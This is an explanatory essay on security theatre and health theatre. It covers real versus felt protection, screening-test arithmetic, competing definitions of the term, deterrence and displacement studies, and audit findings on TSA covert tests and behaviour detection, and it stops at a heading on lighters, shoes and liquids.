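# Security theatre and health theatre: measures that reassure without protecting

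## Being protected, feeling protected, and how each is measured

Some measures that governments, hospitals and companies take in the name of protection reassure people without protecting them. The American security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), calls such security measures security theatre, and the legal scholar Govind Persad uses the parallel term health theatre for medical screening and care that only simulate protection against illness. To apply either term to a real case, one needs separate kinds of evidence for how much a measure protects people and how much they believe it does.

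Schneier's examples include the soldiers who stood in American airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with guns that, he writes, had no bullets. Sixteen days after the attacks, President George W. Bush (2001) announced in *Remarks to Airline Employees in Chicago, Illinois* that the federal government would pay for governors to call up the National Guard, a military reserve that the states run, and place guardsmen at airport inspection stations. He spoke of "visible security measures" that would let travellers know the government was serious. He also promised stronger cockpit doors and more air marshals, who would fly in plain clothes. By the National Guard's count, more than 7,000 guardsmen served in 442 airports.

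That was true only in some places. *National Guard tight-lipped on whether guns had ammo in isle airports* (Fujimori, 2002) reports that guardsmen in Pennsylvania said 16 airports there had banned loaded weapons for more than seven months, and a New York spokesman confirmed that his state's soldiers carried empty M-16s. But when a newspaper asked 19 other states, a dozen said their soldiers' weapons were loaded and seven declined to comment. In Los Angeles the rifles were empty on the first day, although Guard officials had promised a day earlier that they would be loaded. A Guard spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that this was a common safety precaution ordered by the Federal Aviation Administration (*Troops Posted at LAX, S.F. Airport*, 2001).

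The National Guard soldiers posted at airports may have protected people even though their guns weren't loaded. Soldiers on guard duty often keep their ammunition in a pouch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A., S.F. Airports to Get National Guard*, and someone trying to smuggle a weapon through a checkpoint wants to avoid a gunfight there. A spokesperson in Los Angeles described the troops as an extra set of eyes and ears. Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* argues that they weren't even that, because they lacked the training to be useful at a checkpoint. Neither the spokesperson nor Schneier offered a measurement to support the claim.

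### Safety as a fact and as a feeling

The distinction behind the dispute is an old one in the study of foreign policy. Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, wrote that objective security measures the absence of threats to the things a nation already has and values, and subjective security the absence of fear that someone will attack them. Schneier calls these "reality" and "feeling". Either can be high or low regardless of the other, which gives four combinations.

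People in Wolfers's own country, the United States, were for a long time both safe and confident of their safety. No enemy could plausibly have attacked the country, and its people gave security little serious thought and turned out to be no worse off for it. Then the danger changed and, by Wolfers's account, both government and public were slow to notice, so they felt safe when they were not. *The Meaning of ‘Security’*, a chapter on how to define the word, gives a starker example of this in the *Titanic*, which most of its passengers believed could not sink.

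People can also be safe and afraid. The political scientist John Mueller puts the chance that a terrorist will kill a given passenger on a flight at 1 in 80 million, according to the Mershon Center's *Sky-high spending?*, yet many people who boarded planes in late 2001 were afraid. Schneier's example is parents who worry that their newborn will be abducted from the hospital. He calculates that risk at about 1 in 375,000, compared with 1 in 145 that an infant will die from any cause. Other people are in danger and know it, like the British who feared Hitler's air force in the late 1930s.

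Wolfers added a caveat to his own distinction, writing that nobody can measure the chance of a future attack "objectively" and that it always remains a matter of judgement. When the French asked for extra guarantees against Germany after the First World War, other powers suspected hysteria, but in hindsight the French look rather better than their critics. An expert who tells a frightened public that it is safe is therefore also giving an estimate, though perhaps a much better-informed one than the public's. It doesn't follow that safety is only a state of mind, since the confidence of the *Titanic*'s passengers did not make the ship any safer. *The Meaning of ‘Security’* argues that the objective sense is basic because to feel secure is to believe, rightly or wrongly, that one is secure, whereas being secure cannot be restated as a belief about anything.

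### Real protection and felt protection

Safety is a condition that people are in. A measure is something that changes it, and the change is what matters for judging the measure. Call it real protection:

*real protection = expected harm without the measure − expected harm with the measure*

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) use a version of this to estimate the benefit of measures against attacks on aircraft. They multiply the probability of a successful attack without the measure, the loss from such an attack, and the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the measure there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cost $10 billion. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A measure that foils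 or deters a quarter of such attacks reduces this to $150 million, so its real protection is worth $50 million a year. Stewart and Mueller subtract the measure's cost from its benefit to find the net benefit.

Nobody knows the probability of an attack, so Stewart and Mueller calculate how likely one would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. A lightweight barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit while the crew have the door open would pay for itself if there were one otherwise successful attack every 200 years. Air marshals would do so only if there were more than two a year. These results still depend on estimates of the loss and of the risk reduction, but a reader who disagrees about the threat can see which measures the disagreement affects.

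"Without the measure" means that every other measure stays in place. If existing defences stop 90 of every 100 hijacking attempts, and a new one, working independently of them, stops half of those that reach it, then it faces only ten attempts and stops five. With no other defences, it would stop fifty. The same lock or guard can therefore give a lot of protection in one place and very little in another. Stewart and Mueller admit that independence is an assumption. Screening that keeps guns off a plane, for instance, also makes an air marshal's job easier.

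Felt protection is the audience's estimate of the same difference in expected harm. The audience is everyone whose sense of safety the measure affects, which can include people who are not at risk themselves, such as voters who never fly.

Felt protection is close to feeling safe but not identical with it, as reactions to the airport soldiers show. Glader (2002), in *National Guard troops leave California airports after months on duty*, collected passengers' opinions when the soldiers left in May 2002, after eight months and at a cost to the state of about $40 million. One man in San Francisco was sorry to see them go and felt more comfortable with them than with their replacements. Another, in Los Angeles, granted that they were a visual deterrent to troublemakers but said they had not made him feel any safer about flying. An English businessman had told the Los Angeles Times in October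 2001 that the sight shocked him and reminded him of going into Belfast. He may well have thought the soldiers useful. A traveller can believe that armed men prevent attacks and still be more frightened by them, because their presence suggests that attacks are likelier than he had supposed. A survey that asks only whether people feel safe mixes these two effects. To measure felt protection, the interviewer has to ask how much more dangerous things would be without the measure.

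Comparing the world before and after a security measure can also mislead people about how much real protection it gives. Schneier (2008), in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, imagines a national antiterrorism system with no attacks before or after it, and asks how anyone would know whether it worked. California also had soldiers on four of its bridges, and kept them there when the airport troops went home. "The threat is still there", a Guard colonel told Glader, before asking whether anyone had done anything yet and answering no himself. The absence of attacks is what one would expect if the patrols had frightened attackers off, or if nobody had planned to attack a bridge.

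A fall in harm can also mislead. Abductions of newborns dropped sharply in the years before Schneier wrote about them, and he gives most of the credit to education programmes at hospitals. A hospital that had fitted babies with electronic anti-theft tags over the same period, and then compared the figures, would have wrongly credited the tags. Authorities also tend to adopt measures after an unusually bad year, and an ordinary year usually follows whatever they do. Conversely, a good measure can look useless if harm rises after it is adopted but would have risen further without it.

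### What an alarm is worth

Many of the measures in airports and clinics are tests that sort people or bags into those that need a closer look and those that don't. Two figures describe how well a test sorts: sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, and specificity, the share of harmless cases it passes. A false positive is an alarm or abnormal result where there is no threat or disease.

Neither sensitivity nor specificity gives the chance that an alarm is correct, because that also depends on how common real cases are. Suppose 0.5% of 100,000 people have a disease, and a test for it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The test flags 450 of the 500 ill people and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,500 healthy people, which is 4,975.

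| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| Negative result | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,425 people who test positive, 450 (8.3%) are ill. This share is the positive predictive value. Most people guess a far higher figure when they hear "90% sensitive", because they think about the ill people the test detects and forget how many healthy people it could wrongly flag. If 20% of the 100,000 were ill, the same test would give 18,000 true positives and 4,000 false ones, so about 82% of the positives would be correct.

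False alarms are a bigger problem when screening for attackers, because attackers are so rare. If one passenger in ten million carries a bomb, a scanner with these error rates has a 90% chance of flagging that passenger, but it also raises about half a million false alarms. Staff who have never seen a correct alarm may well stop taking alarms seriously.

By comparison, only 50 of the 94,575 negative results are wrong, so a person with a negative result has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being ill, down from 1 in 200 before the test. Someone who credits the test with all of that safety, when most of it was there already, feels more protected by the test than they are.

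A test with a low predictive value can still be worth using. If follow-up testing is cheap and harmless and early treatment saves lives, 450 early diagnoses may justify 4,975 false alarms. Even a perfectly accurate test may not improve patients' health if doctors can't treat the disease. The 450 successes in the table also include any cases of overdiagnosis, in which the test finds a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. To learn whether a test reduces harm, researchers have to track what happens to people after they get their results.

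### Evidence that a measure works

In a covert test, officials pose as attackers and try to get a forbidden object past staff who have not been warned. The result estimates the measure's sensitivity under working conditions, for the objects and tricks the testers chose. A poor result counts against any measure meant only to catch things. But the test does not measure how many real attackers exist or how many the measure deters.

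Deterrence protects by making an attacker decide not to try. An empty rifle may deter as well as a loaded one, as long as the attacker doesn't know it is empty. Hawaii's National Guard refused to reveal whether its airport soldiers had ammunition, and its spokesman told Fujimori that the ambiguity was deliberate because terrorists would like to know. On this view, the soldiers gave real protection by keeping attackers misinformed or unsure, and a covert test would not measure any of that protection. However, Hawaii offered no evidence that anyone was deterred.

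Deterrence has to be weighed against displacement, which happens when an attacker responds to a measure by switching to another target or method. Schneier gives the example of a country that spends billions defending its railways, only for terrorists to bomb a shopping mall. A salesman in the queue at Los Angeles similarly called the soldiers "cosmetic" and expected the next attack to come somewhere else. Moving harm elsewhere doesn't prevent it, so real protection has to be measured across all the places an attacker might go.

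Randomised trials give the best estimate of what would have happened without the measure. Researchers choose at random who gets it, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else, and then compare how much harm each group suffers. This comparison captures deterrence as well as the measure's other effects. The harm must be common enough to count, so trials can answer many questions about crime and disease but few about terrorism. In a natural experiment, something other than the researcher, such as an abrupt decision or an administrative border, determines who gets the measure. The comparison then depends on the assumption that the groups would otherwise have fared alike. The airport deployment was roughly a natural experiment, with loaded rifles in some states and empty ones in others, but attacks on airports are too rare for a count of them to show whether the two policies differed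 in effect.

Blair and Weintraub (2023), in *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, evaluated recurring military patrols of crime hot spots in Cali, Colombia. Soldiers patrolled randomly chosen city blocks, and the researchers used official crime records and surveys of more than 10,000 residents. The patrols had no effect on crime while they lasted and harmful effects after they ended, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Military Policing Program in Colombia*. Displacement can't easily explain the lack of benefit, because offenders who moved to unpatrolled blocks would have made the patrolled ones look better. But if the soldiers also deterred crime on neighbouring blocks, the comparison would have hidden some of the benefit.

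The programme also improved residents' opinions of the military and increased their demand for soldiers in domestic law enforcement, according to Florida International University's *Mano Dura*, an abstract of a talk by Weintraub. Wanting more patrols is only a rough proxy for believing that patrols prevent crime, but demand rose even though nothing in the city's crime records justified it.

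## What security theatre is

Schneier has defined security theatre several times, and his wordings don't quite agree. *Security Theater*, by the etymologist Barry Popik, traces the term to Schneier's book on security after the September 11 attacks. In *Beyond Fear*, Schneier (2003) wrote that a security measure should give people a feeling of security in addition to the reality, but that some measures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". He called those theatre, and "palliative at best". In 2007 he described theatre as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure", and in 2009 he wrote of measures that make people feel more secure "without doing anything to actually improve their security".

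The 2003 and 2009 definitions depend on what a measure does, while the 2007 definition depends on what its designers wanted. The 2007 definition therefore also covers a measure meant to calm the public that happens to stop attackers.

Others have used the term for measures that may do a little good. Popik quotes Kip Hawley, who ran the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that searches American air passengers. "Taking lighters away is security theater," Hawley said in 2007, when the agency was about to let most lighters back on planes because the ban had done little to make flying safer. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* uses the phrase "without significantly improving security", which also allows for a small benefit.

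Whether a measure counts as security theatre can also depend on its cost. In *Beyond Fear*, Schneier judged that only two changes after September 11 had been effective: stronger cockpit doors and passengers who had learned to fight back. He called everything else "only minimally effective, at best, and not worth the trade-offs". In a 2018 blog post, collected in *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, he calls most airport security theatre and asks whether each measure is worth the money, time and inconvenience. The post discusses an internal TSA study of what would happen if the agency stopped screening passengers at small airports. The study estimated that this would save $115 million a year, with a "small (nonzero)" increase in risk. If that is right, the screening does protect people, and anyone who calls it theatre must mean that it protects them too little to justify the expense.

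These uses amount to three definitions:

- By effect, security theatre is a measure that gives felt protection with little or no real protection.
- By purpose, it is a measure that its designers meant mainly to reassure people.
- By cost, it is a measure whose real protection is worth less than its price.

### Five test cases

Many measures fit all three definitions, so the differences are easy to miss. Five cases bring them out.

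A shopkeeper puts up a dummy camera that thieves take for a real one. A stadium's guards search every bag by a method that misses nearly all weapons, though the people who designed the search believe it works. A village library that has never had any trouble installs a working metal detector. A government agency screens passengers' records without their knowledge, using a program that is no better than chance at picking out attackers.

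The remaining case is a measure that is both visible and effective, and surveillance cameras in car parks are a fair example. Gill et al. found that crime fell by 80% in car parks where the risk had been high and by 62% where it had been medium. In low-risk car parks it fell by 37%, which could have been chance. The police also used evidence from the cameras to arrest known offenders. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), a British summary of the research, reports that cameras reduce crime overall and rates the quality of the evidence as very strong. A council might still pay for such cameras only to calm voters.

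| Is it theatre? | By effect | By purpose | By cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy camera that fools thieves | No | No | No |
| Useless search, sincere designers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Working detector, negligible risk | Yes, if readers feel much safer | Depends why the library bought it | Yes, unless it was almost free |
| Useless program that nobody notices | No | No | Yes |
| Working cameras, bought to calm voters | No | Yes | No, at a reasonable price |

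### Why effect should decide

People who ask whether a measure is theatre usually want to know whether it protects anyone, which the purpose definition doesn't settle. Imagine two towns that buy the same cameras and see the same fall in crime, where one mayor wanted less crime and the other wanted to look busy. Under the purpose definition, only the second town's cameras are theatre, although the cameras protect both towns equally. The stadium search presents the opposite problem, because it leaves the crowd unprotected but doesn't count as theatre if its designers were sincere.

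A measure's purpose is also hard to establish, because a committee may have several and outsiders have to guess. Schneier wrote only that he thinks hospitals put electronic bracelets on newborns to reassure mothers, and readers of his essay, including an obstetrician, replied that the real aim was to avoid lawsuits or mix-ups.

The cost definition has a different fault, because whether a measure counts as theatre depends on its price. If a scanner's maker halves the price, the scanner might stop being theatre without protecting anyone better. A worthless sign that costs nothing and convinces everybody would hardly count, since nobody has overpaid for it. Air marshals might count, since by Stewart and Mueller's estimate they are worth their price only if attacks are frequent. But if an expensive measure stops some attacks, a critic can simply call it a bad purchase. The agency's secret program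 is also just a waste of money, since it involves no public display.

The library's metal detector is the awkward case for the effect definition, because it would catch a gunman but there is almost no expected harm for it to remove. If the library would otherwise have one shooting every 10,000 years, even a perfect detector would prevent only a ten-thousandth of a shooting a year. A reader raised the same difficulty about the bracelets, which, unlike other theatre, seemed likely to work if someone did try to take a baby. The detector misleads visitors who think it has made a dangerous building safe, but not a librarian who knows how little harm it prevents and values it accordingly. A low probability isn't enough to make a risk negligible. A meltdown at a nuclear power station is very unlikely, but it would do so much damage that a device to prevent one could remove a great deal of expected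 harm.

Purpose still matters for deciding whom to blame. The designers of the stadium search made a mistake, but if they learn that it misses nearly all weapons and keep telling the crowd that it works, they are deceiving people. An official who knew from the start is more to blame. The cameras aren't theatre, because they reduced crime, but the mayor who wanted to look busy deserves little credit for that.

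Defining security theatre by its effects has drawbacks. The word "theatre" suggests performers who know they are performing, and in 2008 a reader of Schneier complained, in *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, that it implies deceit or fraud. The effect definition implies neither, so people may take the term for a stronger accusation than it is. The definition also leaves out shows of security that reassure nobody, such as soldiers posted in a station who only frighten the passengers. The word "little" in the definition has no exact cut-off. Finally, effects can be harder to establish than motives. A leaked memo can settle what an official intended, but there may never be enough data to settle whether the soldiers in American airports deterred an attack.

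### Can a show deter?

Defenders of an apparently useless measure sometimes reply that attackers believe in it too. Their argument has two premises:

1. Attackers cannot tell the show from the substance.
2. The attackers whom the show deters do not go elsewhere.

Some people conclude that a show of security protects by deterring attackers. If they are right about a particular measure, it isn't theatre, because deterrence is real protection. But a measure can only deter an attack that somebody would otherwise have carried out. A metal detector at a library deters no one if no gunman would have come anyway.

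Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from buses. In the mid-1980s Go-Ahead Northern, a bus company in northern England, was spending about £250,000 a year repairing damage to its double-deckers, and it blamed schoolchildren for much of it. In November 1985, according to Poyner's *Video Cameras and Bus Vandalism* (1988), the company started running a bus with two cameras and a video recorder. When staff found damage, they took the tape to the culprit's school. One father refused to believe his daughter had written on a window in lipstick until he saw the recording, then paid £25. The company reported that damage to that bus had almost stopped within weeks.

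The following August the depot equipped a second bus with working cameras and three more with dummies. About 75 of its 80 buses still had neither. Yet by May 1987 seat repairs across the depot had fallen to a third of what they had been a year earlier, and the number of cleaners had gone from six to two. Poyner's explanation is that the children knew about the cameras but not how few there were. On school visits, company staff had told them that every bus had a camera hidden behind the mirror on the top deck.

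It is unclear how much the three dummies contributed. The repair records didn't separate one bus from another, and they began only after the first video bus was in service. The school visits and a television programme about the cameras could each have changed the children's behaviour. The dummies also depended on the real cameras, which had caught children from the local schools. With dummies alone, the depot would have had no tapes to send to the schools. Barker and Bridgeman (1994) concluded that publicity alone doesn't prevent vandalism, and that surveillance works especially well if offenders expect immediate reprisals.

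Offenders elsewhere have also overestimated the reach of real, working security systems. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994) describes a university library whose electronic security system couldn't detect stolen audiovisual cassettes, yet thefts of cassettes fell as sharply as thefts of books. In parts of New Jersey, annoying phone calls fell by about 20% after caller ID was introduced, though only 1 to 2% of customers had it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that thefts and vandalism in a university's four car parks fell from 138 incidents to 65 in the year after a camera went up, and fell just as much in the one car park the camera didn't cover.

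A bluff can also lose its effect over time. Clarke and Weisburd doubt that dummy measures would fool offenders for long in many settings, and Poyner thought the children might eventually learn which buses had cameras. *The new normal of web camera theft on campus during COVID-19* raises a similar possibility for warning signs, that thieves will deliberately wait until the novelty has worn off.

Terrorists who plan carefully are harder to fool than children on a bus. Schneier wrote in 2018 that even basic measures will deter or detect amateurs, while professionals will find a way round the strictest. Professionals can often find out with little effort what security they face. He imagines a plotter whose six recruits all apply for the TSA's scheme of lighter screening for approved travellers. The three who are approved go on the mission. The first premise is therefore most plausible for impulsive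 or badly informed offenders, and only while something sustains their belief.

The second premise is about displacement. For *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012) put up signs with a picture of watching eyes above bicycle racks in three parts of a university campus where thefts were common. Over the next twelve months, thefts there were 62% lower than in the previous twelve, but thefts on the rest of the campus were 65% higher. The paper concludes that the signs worked and pushed thieves towards other racks. With those percentages, total thefts fell only if the three places had started with at least slightly more thefts than the rest of the campus.

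That result is worse than usual. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cites a review of 33 studies of crime prevention in which 91% found little or no displacement, where "little" means any amount smaller than the reduction in crime. When a German law made motorcyclists wear helmets, motorcycle thefts fell and few thieves switched to cars or bicycles. Clarke and Weisburd suggest that neither offers the same thrill. They also admit that displacement is very hard to rule out. If burglars who gave up burglary moved into fraud, robbery and drug dealing, the increase in each could be too small to distinguish from normal variation in the crime figures.

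People are more likely to go elsewhere when they have good alternatives, and terrorists have many. Schneier points out that a terrorist who encounters a random bag search at one underground station can walk to the next, and the United States has five million commercial buildings they could attack instead. The second premise is therefore weakest for terrorists, the attackers the public fears most.

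However, the argument doesn't need quite so strong a premise, because an attack that moves to another target may do less damage. Schneier considers the money wasted in his example of the railways and the shopping mall, but in the same essay he grants that aeroplanes attract terrorists because a small bomb can kill everyone on board. Diverting a bomber from a plane to a mall might therefore save a lot of lives.

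A successful bluff can also do harm. Clarke and Weisburd warn that dummy measures may give the public a false sense of security. Someone who parks in a dark corner because of a dummy camera takes a risk she would otherwise have avoided, and any harm that comes to her has to be weighed against any crime the camera deters.

### Two mistakes in making the charge

A security measure that fails most of the time can still be useful in combination with others, although critics sometimes conclude from its failures that it is useless. *Beyond Fear* recommends defence in depth, which means overlapping measures so that no single weakness is fatal. Suppose attackers must get past three checks, each of which independently stops 40% of those who reach it. Each check misses 60% of the attackers who reach it, but only about 22% of all attackers get past all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). If the authorities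 abolish one check, 36% get through.

Officials can abuse this reasoning because it seems to excuse any failure. A check that stops nobody adds no protection, even when it is one of many. Multiplying the checks' failure rates also overstates their combined protection when one trick can beat them all. For example, a good forged passport gets its owner past any number of guards who look only at passports.

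A measure that is easy to cheat can still be useful if most people don't cheat. In 2022 Schneier defended the paper cards that Americans showed in restaurants as proof of vaccination against COVID-19, although he could easily have forged one. One terrorist with a false card can cause a catastrophe, whereas a few unvaccinated diners make little difference to an epidemic. He said he had felt safer in New York's restaurants "because of that security theater". If he was right that the cards helped, they weren't theatre by the effect definition or by most of his own definitions.

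The other mistake is to call a measure needless because it succeeded. This is usually called the preparedness paradox. People prepare for a danger, the preparations prevent the harm, and the absence of harm makes the preparations look like an overreaction. A new manager at the bus depot in 1987 would have found clean buses and hardly any vandalism. He could easily have asked why the company was paying for cameras and school visits, when they were quite possibly the reason the buses were clean.

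Schneier comes close to treating a short period without attacks as evidence that a security measure is useless. In March 2020 the TSA let passengers carry 12-ounce bottles of hand sanitiser, although its limit for liquids was 3.4 ounces. Schneier took this as an admission that the limit was theatre, and added that planes would not have blown up if the agency had lifted the restriction a week earlier. He was almost certainly right about that week, but the same would be true if the limit had been stopping one bomber every ten years. The agency also hadn't given up checking the bottles, as it had warned that staff might have to screen them separately.

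The paradox doesn't prove that a measure works either. As with the soldiers on California's bridges, that takes more evidence than the absence of incidents. The bus company had tapes of children doing damage, which showed that the threat was real. It could have learned more by removing the cameras from some of its buses and comparing the repair bills. With terrorism, investigators may have to settle for evidence of plots that people began and dropped.

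### Honest failures and decoys

"It didn't work" can mean that a measure failed once or that it never protected anyone. A good lock that a skilled burglar picks has failed, but it wasn't theatre, because it made burglary less likely. The stadium search never made anyone much safer, and it is theatre for as long as the crowd believes in it, even though its designers were honest. If everyone learns how ineffective it is and the guards keep searching bags because the rules require it, the search is no longer theatre but a pointless chore.

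*Rational Astrologies and Security* (Schneier and Kelsey, 2025) would call some of these chores "rational astrologies": things people treat as though they work, for social or institutional reasons, despite little evidence that they do. A software developer might follow an outdated security rule because persuading his boss to drop it would be harder. The rule is theatre only if it makes somebody feel protected, and it may not, since the developer needn't believe in it and the software's users may never have heard of it.

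A decoy protects by misleading attackers, while security theatre reassures by misleading the people it is supposed to protect. A dummy camera in a shop would deter thieves just as well if every customer knew it was fake and kept quiet about it. If the thieves find out and the customers don't, the camera changes from a decoy into theatre. It can also be both at once, if it deters a few thieves but convinces customers that it deters all of them. In that case, what matters is how much the customers overestimate its effect.

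### Four questions to ask of a measure

1. Which harm is it meant to reduce?
2. By what path does it reduce that harm?
3. What result would show that it had failed?
4. Who feels safer because of it?

The goal of a security measure has to be specific enough to check. "Security" is too vague, since almost anything can improve it in some sense. The goal also shouldn't be so narrow that displacement looks like success. If a transport authority aims only for fewer bombs at one station, a measure that drives bombers to the next station would meet that goal.

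The second question is hard to answer for many measures. One of Schneier's standard examples is the guard in an office lobby who asks visitors for photo identification. He writes that nobody has ever explained how this provides security, since terrorists have identity cards too. If the guard had a list of people to keep out, the check could provide some security, though a forged card would still defeat it. A measure can work by catching attackers, deterring them or limiting the damage they do, and anyone defending the guard should be able to say which of these applies.

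The third question helps identify people who treat every outcome as support for a measure. If someone takes a year without attacks as proof that the patrols work, and an attack as proof that the city needs more of them, no result could count against the patrols.

In August 2026 Schneier worried that clothing with patterns meant to confuse facial recognition systems was "mostly security theater", because nobody had tested it seriously and a new version of the software could defeat a pattern that had worked before. This example shows how much one can learn from the questions without much data. The harm is that a camera identifies the wearer, and the pattern is supposed to prevent this by making the software misread the face. A tester could easily recognise failure by walking past current systems in the clothes and counting how often they identified him. Under the effect definition, the lack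 of testing leaves open whether the clothes are security theatre. The buyers who feel safer are also the people at risk. Someone who trusts the pattern may walk past a camera that she would otherwise have avoided.

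## How airport and transit security measures performed when tested

Much of the public evidence on whether American airport security protects anyone comes from two sets of auditors who check the TSA's work. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the TSA's parent department, sends staff through checkpoints with forbidden objects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examines what the TSA spends and how it assesses whether that spending is effective.

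### Covert tests at checkpoints

In June 2015 ABC News learned that undercover staff from the inspector general's office had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 trials (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. In one trial an alarm went off and screeners searched the tester by hand, but they still missed the fake bomb.

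DHS OIG tested how well three parts of airport screening work together to find threats: body scanners, the software that marks suspicious spots on an outline of the body, and the screeners who follow up those marks. The official summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration’s Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), omits the number of tests and the results because both are secret.

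In *TSA*, his testimony to Congress as inspector general, Roth (2015) described multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes. The results were consistent across airports, with failures in equipment, procedures and people. In 2013 the head of the TSA had answered bad results by calling the agency's own covert testers "super terrorists" who knew the screening rules exactly and could hide things better than any real terrorist. That explanation doesn't apply to Roth's testers, who were auditors with no special knowledge or training. ABC reported that "Red Teams" had visited dozens of airports, which conflicts with Roth's account, so the leaked figure may be right even though some of the details reported with it are wrong.

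Seventy trials is a small sample, but it is enough to rule out a good detection rate. If the trials were independent, a checkpoint with a true detection rate above about 12% would very rarely catch only three of 70 such objects.

The DHS inspector general's office tested checkpoints again in 2017. Its report, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), mentions weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures and makes eight recommendations, but again gives no miss rate. When ABC asked a source whether the miss rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark", and called this an improvement (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). CBS News put the rate at more than 70%, according to FOX 11's *TSA agents routinely fail security tests, federal probe finds*. If the two rounds of tests were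 comparable, which outsiders can't check, screeners had gone from catching about one object in 23 to catching one in four or five.

According to GAO, the TSA found in 2015 that one of its two covert testing programmes had produced pass rates that were probably too high. The agency hired a contractor to validate the results independently. GAO's *Aviation Security*, the public version of a classified report from January 2019, says the agency had improved its tests but should do more about the weaknesses that testers found. Roth's office tested checked-bag screening in 2014 and saw no improvement since 2009, although the TSA had spent more than $550 million on it in between.

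Roth argued that somebody still has to screen every passenger in some way, because intelligence agencies may not know who the attackers are. They had not known of 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers.

### Watching for suspicious behaviour

The TSA also tried to identify dangerous people by their behaviour. In a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), officers watched travellers for signs of stress, fear or deception, and used a points system to decide whom to pull aside for extra screening. The agency began trying this in October 2003. It then introduced SPOT nationwide without first establishing a scientific basis for it, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010).

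About 2 billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports between May 2004 and August 2008. The officers sent 151,943 of them for extra screening and referred 14,104 of those to the police, who made 1,083 arrests. GAO reviewed the reasons for the arrests and found that 427 people were in the country illegally, 209 had outstanding warrants, 166 carried fraudulent documents and 125 had suspected drugs. TSA officials identified no direct link to terrorism in any of the cases, and they didn't know whether SPOT had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

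GAO also found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. This is weaker evidence that SPOT failed than critics often claim. GAO did not establish that a behaviour officer had observed any of the 16, and some were flying abroad to train or fight rather than to attack the plane. Officers stopped only about one passenger in 13,000. Even if they had been a hundred times likelier to stop a plotter than anyone else, they would have had about an 84% chance of missing all 23 journeys. But if officers were watching, the misses make it unlikely that SPOT caught most of the plotters who walked past.

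GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) provides stronger evidence against behaviour detection itself. It cites four reviews, covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years, which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. Of 25 behaviour detection officers GAO interviewed, 21 said some of the signs they looked for were subjective. Referral rates also varied widely between airports.

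A DHS study completed in April 2011 supported SPOT. Passengers chosen by SPOT officers were more likely than passengers chosen at random to produce a "high-risk" result, such as a fraudulent document. Random selection was the right comparison, but the officers knew which passengers had been chosen at random and may have searched their own picks harder. The department also added airports partway through, so differences between seasons and places could have affected the comparison. And people with false passports are not usually bombers, so an officer who was good at finding them could still be useless at finding bombers.

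Roth thought SPOT expensive and ineffective, but gave two cases in which officials stopped terrorists because of how they behaved. In 1999 a customs officer found Ahmed Ressam's manner odd and had his car searched, which revealed explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. In 2001 an immigration officer turned a man away because his answers were evasive, and he had been due to join the September 11 hijackers. However, both officials were dealing with a traveller at the border, and one can't judge a method by two successes without knowing how often such suspicions were unfounded.

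The TSA ended SPOT, its behaviour-detection programme, as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 staff into ordinary screening. It had cut its list of behavioural signs from 94 to 36 and sent GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO judged that 175 offered no valid evidence and the other three supported only eight of the signs.

### Looking for one passenger in 100 million

Attackers are so rare that even a much better programme would have produced almost only false alarms. If one passenger in 100 million is an attacker, a test that flags 95% of attackers and 1% of other passengers will raise about a million false alarms for every attacker it flags.

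An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies this reasoning to SPOT. It assumes that 50 terrorists board American flights in a decade, among 2 million travellers a day, and that officers correctly judge 99% of both terrorists and other travellers. A passenger they flagged would then have about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of being a terrorist.

But SPOT officers flagged far fewer than 1% of passengers, only one in 13,000 by GAO's figure. At that rate, and with Cato's assumption about how many terrorists there are, about one in 11,000 referrals would have been correct if officers had caught every terrorist, compared with about one in 146 million if they had done no better than chance. Being selective could therefore have helped a great deal, but almost everyone flagged would still have been innocent.

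Whether so many false alarms are a serious problem depends on what follows them. If a screener could settle each of the million with a one-minute search, then at 2 million passengers a day the searches would take about 330 hours of work daily, spread over 450 airports. An agency of the TSA's size could manage that. A second test, as accurate as the first and independent of it, would reduce the million false alarms to 10,000 and still catch about nine attackers in ten overall. The rarity of attackers therefore defeats only the kinds of mass screening in which an alarm leads to something burdensome, such as a police interview, or in which staff see so many false alarms that they stop looking properly. The tester who set off an alarm in 2015 got past the second test, the hand search, after the first had worked.

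### Lighters, shoes and liquids

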